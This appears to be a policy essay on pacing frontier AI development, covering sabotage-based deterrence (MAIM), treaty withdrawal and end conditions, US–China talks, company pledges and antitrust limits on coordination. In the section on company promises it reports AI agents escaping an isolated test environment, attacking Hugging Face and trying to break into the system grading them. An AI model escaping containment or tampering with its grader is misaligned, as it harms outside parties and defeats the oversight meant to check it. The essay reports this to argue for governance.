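In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A country that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks or covert damage and, as a last resort, with missiles. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes Plan A's threat to destroy compute as a version of MAIM. Under Plan A, however, the country that enforces the deal expects to lose its own new data centres, but the sites are chosen to keep the risk of war low. A country acting under MAIM may keep its computers, but it has to attack sites inside a nuclear power's territory.

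Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is, taking China as the country under threat.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

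Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are personal estimates, but they show that a chain of fairly plausible steps can still be an unreliable basis for policy.

A major weakness of MAIM is that no event clearly justifies an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country can add chips and automate its research gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) considers a similar, older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky to enforce an international moratorium by airstrike if necessary. That proposal depends on there being a level of progress that other countries can watch for, and at which a strike would prevent anything more dangerous. Delaney gives two replies on behalf of MAIM's supporters. The first is that uncertainty can also deter, as when a Russian pilot does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot. The second is that sabotage can begin with small attacks, each of which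 would show the rival what provokes an attack while there was still time to negotiate.

Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubt that governments would see the danger soon enough to consider such drastic steps. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that security agencies will understand the stakes. They argue that even a country's allies would be alarmed if AI systems began designing their successors with little human oversight, because losing control of such systems would endanger everyone.

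Sabotage might also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could make projects so resistant to cyberattacks and covert damage that only the dangerously unstable threat of missiles would remain. To prevent this, a government that favoured MAIM might deliberately leave its projects vulnerable. Delaney says this would mean policies such as building data centres in remote places and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity. But weaker security would also make the models easier to steal. Delaney also says that MAIM could last for years only with good verification, since each side would otherwise be tempted to break out first. Deterrence by sabotage might therefore push countries towards an agreement, but they would still have to verify it.

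### Open withdrawal

A country that announces its withdrawal and keeps to the limits during the notice period gives the others time to prepare. The 1991 START treaty required six months' notice, and its successor New START required three. The Washington naval treaty required two years. When Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, the other naval powers had until the end of 1936 to plan new ships.

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from a treaty that limits training compute. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so if the notice period were longer, members might still be waiting to withdraw when the outsider caught up. But a short period gives the remaining members little time to respond to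 a country that is leaving, which could have spent a year preparing data and code before giving notice. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if every country capable of frontier development had joined.

Countries have also found ways around notice periods. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day of the three-month notice left. In January 2003 it resumed the withdrawal and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. Many members still do not recognise its departure. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START without withdrawing. An AI treaty could require inspections to continue until the last day of notice and treat refusing them as a violation, but this might not deter a country already determined to race.

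A country might still be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to such a treaty generally needs the consent of all the others to leave, though it can sometimes appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a non-party's progress towards more advanced AI could be such a change. No court could make the United States or China comply with a ruling against it.

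### Planned expiry

A fixed end date prevents surprise, but it also lets everyone prepare. Developers could collect data, design models and buy chips for the day the limits end. The threat to resume racing also deters less near that date, because there is little cooperation left to lose. But a follower, at least, has little to gain by cheating late. In Gan's three-year pause, a follower that breaks out after month 31.8 cannot catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

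What happens after a pause ends could matter more than how long it lasts. In Gan's simulations, a race without a pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a two-year mutual pause cuts this to 7%. Both figures assume that the first country to finish somehow also ends the danger from the other. If both programmes instead run to completion, the risk is 79% with the same pause and 99% without it. All these figures follow from the high level of danger in the AI Futures Project's scenario, but the comparison suggests that two years of safety research may achieve little if the slower country then finishes with weaker safeguards.

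### Deciding when the limits should end

The treaties that Finke surveyed set an end date or allow members to leave, but none has a test for whether the danger has passed. He compares seven ways for an AI agreement to relax or end its limits.

| Condition | How to judge it met | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | All parties consent | One party keeps the limits in place after the danger has passed |
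| Fixed time limit | The date arrives | AI may be no safer by then |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | A party states its reasons and gives notice | The others dispute the reasons |
| Progress in preparedness | Experts approve, or AI systems pass agreed tests | Governments reject the experts' view, or the tests miss a danger |
| No AI-related incidents | Records show no serious harm over some period | Somebody stages an incident to keep the limits, or safe old models give false confidence about new ones |
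| A global AI project | The project exists and the parties can monitor it | A country whose membership is essential refuses to join |
| Conditions set later | A new organisation proposes them and the parties accept | The parties never agree |

Finke rates each option on how accurately it reflects the danger, how easily the parties could verify it, how much freedom it leaves them, and whether it has worked before. Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, gets a high rating for accuracy, but it is hard to test. In one trial, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and no tester got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Parties that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the treaty's limits too early.

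Incident records are easier to check but less informative. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious people. A fall in that number might mean that models had become safer, that police had become better at catching criminals, or that fewer people were reporting problems. It would provide almost no evidence about a much stronger model that nobody had yet built.

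A global project would connect the two approaches OpenAI described in 2023, since governments could begin with a limit and later replace it with joint development. Scher and colleagues include such a project among their requirements for ending the halt they propose. Everyone outside the project would still have to obey the original limits. Governments could easily check whether the project existed, who belonged to it and whether inspectors had access, but these checks wouldn't show whether it could build stronger AI safely. The project might also become more powerful than some of its members, so Finke thinks governments may be reluctant to create it, in which case the limits could last indefinitely.

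Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not accept the conditions after five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or let the agreement end. This would give them time to learn before committing to any conditions, but it favours a country that wants to race, because that country could reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. If chip stocks doubled every year, it would also have 32 times as much compute after five years as when it signed. Finke expects the parties to raise the limits in steps. They would need to agree on those steps before the five years ran out, while a country that refused them still had something to lose.

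## Would the United States, China and the companies agree?

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that AI may soon automate AI research, that society may then need time to keep up, and that no company or country can easily slow down while its rivals continue. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints their letter in full.

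This modest request attracted people with very different views. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought the letter didn't go far enough, wrote that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and others put it above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, it would close immediately.

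By one count on 28 July, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are a poor measure of support, because some employees who agreed may not have wanted to sign publicly, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but xAI was absent. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, but did not promise to slow down themselves.

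The table separates what each party had promised by early December 2026 from what it had only endorsed or discussed.

| Party | Promised | Only endorsed or discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To admit embedded evaluators | Limits on the pace of progress, first among democracies and then worldwide |
| OpenAI | To admit embedded evaluators | Developing tools for pacing; Amodei's proposal |
| Google DeepMind and xAI | No comparable pledge | Amodei's proposal, in general terms |
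| United States and China | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Sharing test methods; keeping humans involved in military decisions |

### What the companies have promised

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, two months after an accident at OpenAI. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 of the company's AI agents escaped their isolated environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to break into the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

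He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of the second step. If a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain particular safety certifications before going further. Companies might also limit training compute, or the use of AI to improve AI.

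Anthropic promised only the first of the three steps, committing to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other two are demands, since they depend on rivals and governments. Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would also embed evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead xAI and Google DeepMind, expressed support, but Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports a matching pledge only from Altman. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) calls the first step credible because it costs the company money and limits its freedom. The evaluators would have desks and laptops, see training processes and incident reports, and be free to publish bad news.

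Even the promise leaves out what happens after a bad report. Amodei compares the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An embedded evaluator could tell the public that Anthropic had broken a commitment, but could not fine the company or stop a training run. Amodei does want governments to make the first step compulsory, which could add penalties.

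Money may also affect how freely evaluators speak. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative, Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with a contract that large has a good reason not to upset its client. A public regulator, or a fund that all the companies had to pay into, could choose and pay evaluators instead.

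Companies have also slowed down on their own. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on Astra, according to Holland & Knight, but it released Astra in September. A company that pauses alone can resume whenever it chooses, and its rivals don't have to wait. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of pacing.

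### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The agreements the two governments have announced cover talks, warnings about accidents, and the military use of AI. None of them limits how capable a model may be, how much compute a developer may use, or how fast either country may advance.

In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be any discussions with China if China were leading in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to establish American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". In September, Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of incidents that affect national security. The US trade representative said American export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks, according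 to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea in Washington a few days later. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human experts. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). For instance, the Hugging Face attack did little damage and hit an American company, so the United States might not have had to report it.

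In a speech on 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks should reduce shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of the technology. This exchange could help with a later cap on capability growth, because the two governments would need to agree on tests before agreeing on a maximum score. But it doesn't require either government to act on the results.

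Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Bessent's wording also leaves room for dispute, since he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by China's state news agency that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that Washington was tightening its limits on chips and rented computing.

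The two presidents may meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) lists Russia's attendance, the trade war and relations with Brazil among the biggest open questions, and does not mention a limit on AI. The G20 may struggle to agree on any joint text. Its foreign ministers failed to do so in October, according to *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom.

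### Why both governments reject a slowdown

Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown is the American lead. After the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead of China by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also objected to sharing: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That objection may be a bigger obstacle to a growth cap than his opposition to slowing down, because China could not check American compliance without some access to American data centres. Bessent sounds more open to sharing. He said in September that greater transparency between the two leading AI powers was very important.

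The administration also objects to international rules in general. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Bessent argues that staying ahead is itself a safety measure, because American companies need the lead to defend against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, since a stronger model can help find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them. Being ahead doesn't help if the danger comes from the leading country's own models, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

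Chinese officials have also rejected the companies' calls for pacing. The Foreign Ministry dismissed them as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times. According to Alberto, Xi called them a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's development and keep the country out of global AI governance.

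Amodei's essay gives Beijing some grounds for this suspicion. He writes that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he would have the democracies coordinate before approaching China. A Chinese official could read this as an invitation to accept second place permanently while American officials tighten the supply of chips. Amodei probably had to promise to protect the lead to have any chance of persuading Washington, but that promise makes his plan harder for Beijing to accept.

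A growth cap would therefore need to offer China something, most obviously better access to chips. But that access may be becoming less valuable. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because they are trying to build their own supply. He thinks they are many years behind, so access to better chips would still be worth having. But the United States has kept export controls out of the AI talks and would have to reverse that to make the offer.

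These positions could change. Trump and Xi have both said that AI needs human control, and a serious accident might persuade them that talks and warnings are not enough. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, is also pressing Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But she is only one member, and a law would probably need Trump's signature.

### What restraint by one country would cost

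If the United States slowed down alone, China would eventually catch up. The table shows how many months this would take, assuming both countries now advance at the same speed and China keeps that speed. The first figure for the US lead is Finke's estimate and the other two are Trump's.

| American speed after slowing | 7-month lead | 12-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 28 months | 48 months | 72 months |
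| Half | 14 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Zero | 7 months | 12 months | 18 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't create more time for safety research. With a 12-month lead, the United States could stop for 12 months or go at half speed for 24 before China caught up. Either way, the frontier would then be 12 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Under these assumptions, a country that slows down alone can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead.

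The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This is longer than Finke's seven months, but the two figures are compatible if Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones and would slow down as they had less left to copy, like the follower in Gan's model.

American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of systematically distilling American models, which Beijing denies. If the accusation is true, American restraint is less likely to give China the lead, because Chinese progress that depends on copying American models would slow if those models stopped improving.

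One-sided restraint would therefore give away the American lead only if the slowdown were long. A six-month halt would leave some of the lead even on Finke's figure, and the United States could resume if Chinese models improved faster than expected. Two years, the top of Amodei's range, would probably be too long unless China also slowed down. Even a short halt would use up part of the lead, leaving less time for a pause later, when models may be more dangerous and a pause more valuable. It would also weaken the American bargaining position, if Bessent is right that the two countries are talking only because the United States is ahead.

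A single company can slow down for much less time than a country without losing its lead. Anthropic's best model set the record on the Epoch index in June 2026, and OpenAI's passed it in September. By the same reasoning, a company with a three-month lead could gain three months at most by slowing down on its own. A longer slowdown would require an agreement with its competitors, which may be illegal.

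### Could the companies agree among themselves?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including those between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that pacing could look like a restriction on output. If a court took that view, the companies probably couldn't defend the agreement on safety grounds.

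A safety argument may not help much under the rule of reason either. In 1978 a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because the law is concerned with effects on competition. AI companies might do better if they could show that pacing improved the market, for instance because customers would not buy systems they couldn't trust.

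The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a slowdown. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails the tests, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume only when they have investigated the danger and put adequate safeguards in place. The paper gives four versions of this scheme. Felstead (2025) applied American competition law to each version in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

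| Version | Why companies would pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, if each company really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the companies, with penalties | Considerable, because courts may treat it as an output restriction |
| Mutual auditor | Each company's contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
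| Pausing requirement | A law that a regulator enforces | None |

Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor to a direct contract among companies. They doubt companies would sign a binding contract, and point out that a company that signed could pay the penalty and carry on. With an auditor, every company would face the same tests and none would have to rely on a rival's word. But a pause could cost a developer billions of dollars, so companies may not want to give one organisation that much power. If several auditors shared the work, a company that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

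A private agreement to cap yearly growth would probably be harder to defend than any of these schemes. A coordinated pause starts when a test finds a specific danger, but a growth cap would also hold back models that had passed every test, so it looks more like a plain limit on output.

Competition law could also affect a joint project that the companies started themselves. OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping. Felstead thinks that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that helping would require the rival's consent and might therefore count as an unlawful agreement.

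Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One said industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter would be quicker than a new law but would give less protection, because state governments and private parties could still sue.

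A government could still impose a cap, because companies that slow down when the law requires it are not breaking competition law. The legal problem is greatest for the voluntary start OpenAI suggested in 2023, in which companies would begin limiting themselves before governments required it.

### Would pacing create a cartel?

Critics say the AI companies want a cartel, an agreement among competitors to limit output or raise prices. Il Foglio notes that Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed on the same day that someone should regulate how fast their products improve, and says people would call this a cartel in any other industry. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would suit Anthropic because new companies could not afford to comply, and that it could also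 hold back freely downloadable models, which compete with Anthropic's own.

The economic concern is sound. If the leading companies no longer had to outdo each other every few months, they could spend less on training and sell their existing models for longer. Customers would wait longer for improvements and might pay more. This could happen even if every executive sincerely feared a catastrophe, so Amodei's good intentions don't fully answer the concern.

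His defenders can point out that he says the best method is regulation covering all American frontier companies, including any unwilling to cooperate. Members of a private cartel would normally rather keep regulators away. Embedded evaluators also burden Anthropic now, whatever its rivals do. But established companies have often welcomed rules they could afford to follow and smaller competitors could not, so his support for regulation doesn't rule out a wish to limit competition.

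If each company had a separate yearly allowance, the law would keep the current leaders ahead, and the charge that they were acting as a cartel would be largely justified. A shared ceiling would take away part of their advantage, so if Anthropic and OpenAI supported one, with the light rules for smaller projects that OpenAI proposed in 2023, they would be accepting a loss that a cartel would avoid.

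Il Foglio raises a different objection, that ordinary safety rules might be enough. Governments could require companies to certify that their test environments are secure, give AI agents only the access they need, report accidents quickly, and pay for the harm they negligently cause. These measures would address the faults behind the Hugging Face attack without restricting competition, and governments could adopt them with or without a cap. Amodei would presumably reply that better test environments are not enough if agents are becoming more capable faster than developers learn to control them. The case for accepting less competition depends on whether he is right.

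### What other countries could contribute

According to one comment in thezvi's article, the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and many other countries would follow them. These two do seem to be the countries that have to slow down first, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. But they would need help from others to make a limit last.

The Netherlands and Taiwan could help by selling chip-making equipment and advanced chips only to countries that kept to the agreement. This would put pressure on both the United States and China, although Taiwan would take a serious risk because it relies on American protection. Southeast Asian governments could tell both powers who was renting chips in the region's data centres, and could refuse to let developers move there to escape a cap.

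Other countries could also supply people whom both sides might trust more than each other's officials. If the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries agreed on tests with their Chinese and American counterparts, a future treaty would not have to rely on a scale that one of the two powers had designed. Inspectors from smaller states could work alongside American and Chinese ones and break ties when the two disagreed about the evidence.

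Smaller countries have started arms control before. In 1958 Ireland proposed at the United Nations that countries stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly unanimously backed the idea in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Ireland could not have made either power sign, but it had a proposal ready when they became interested. A group of countries could do the same for AI by drafting a treaty, including the test methods, the voting rules and the procedure for disputes. The ten years between Ireland's proposal and the treaty would be too long for AI, which is a reason to start before the United States and China ask for a draft.

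European governments may be reluctant to lead such an effort while they are trying to catch up. But a shared ceiling would serve their interests better than they suggest in their speeches, because a ceiling near today's frontier would hold back American companies immediately, while a European laboratory might not reach it for years.
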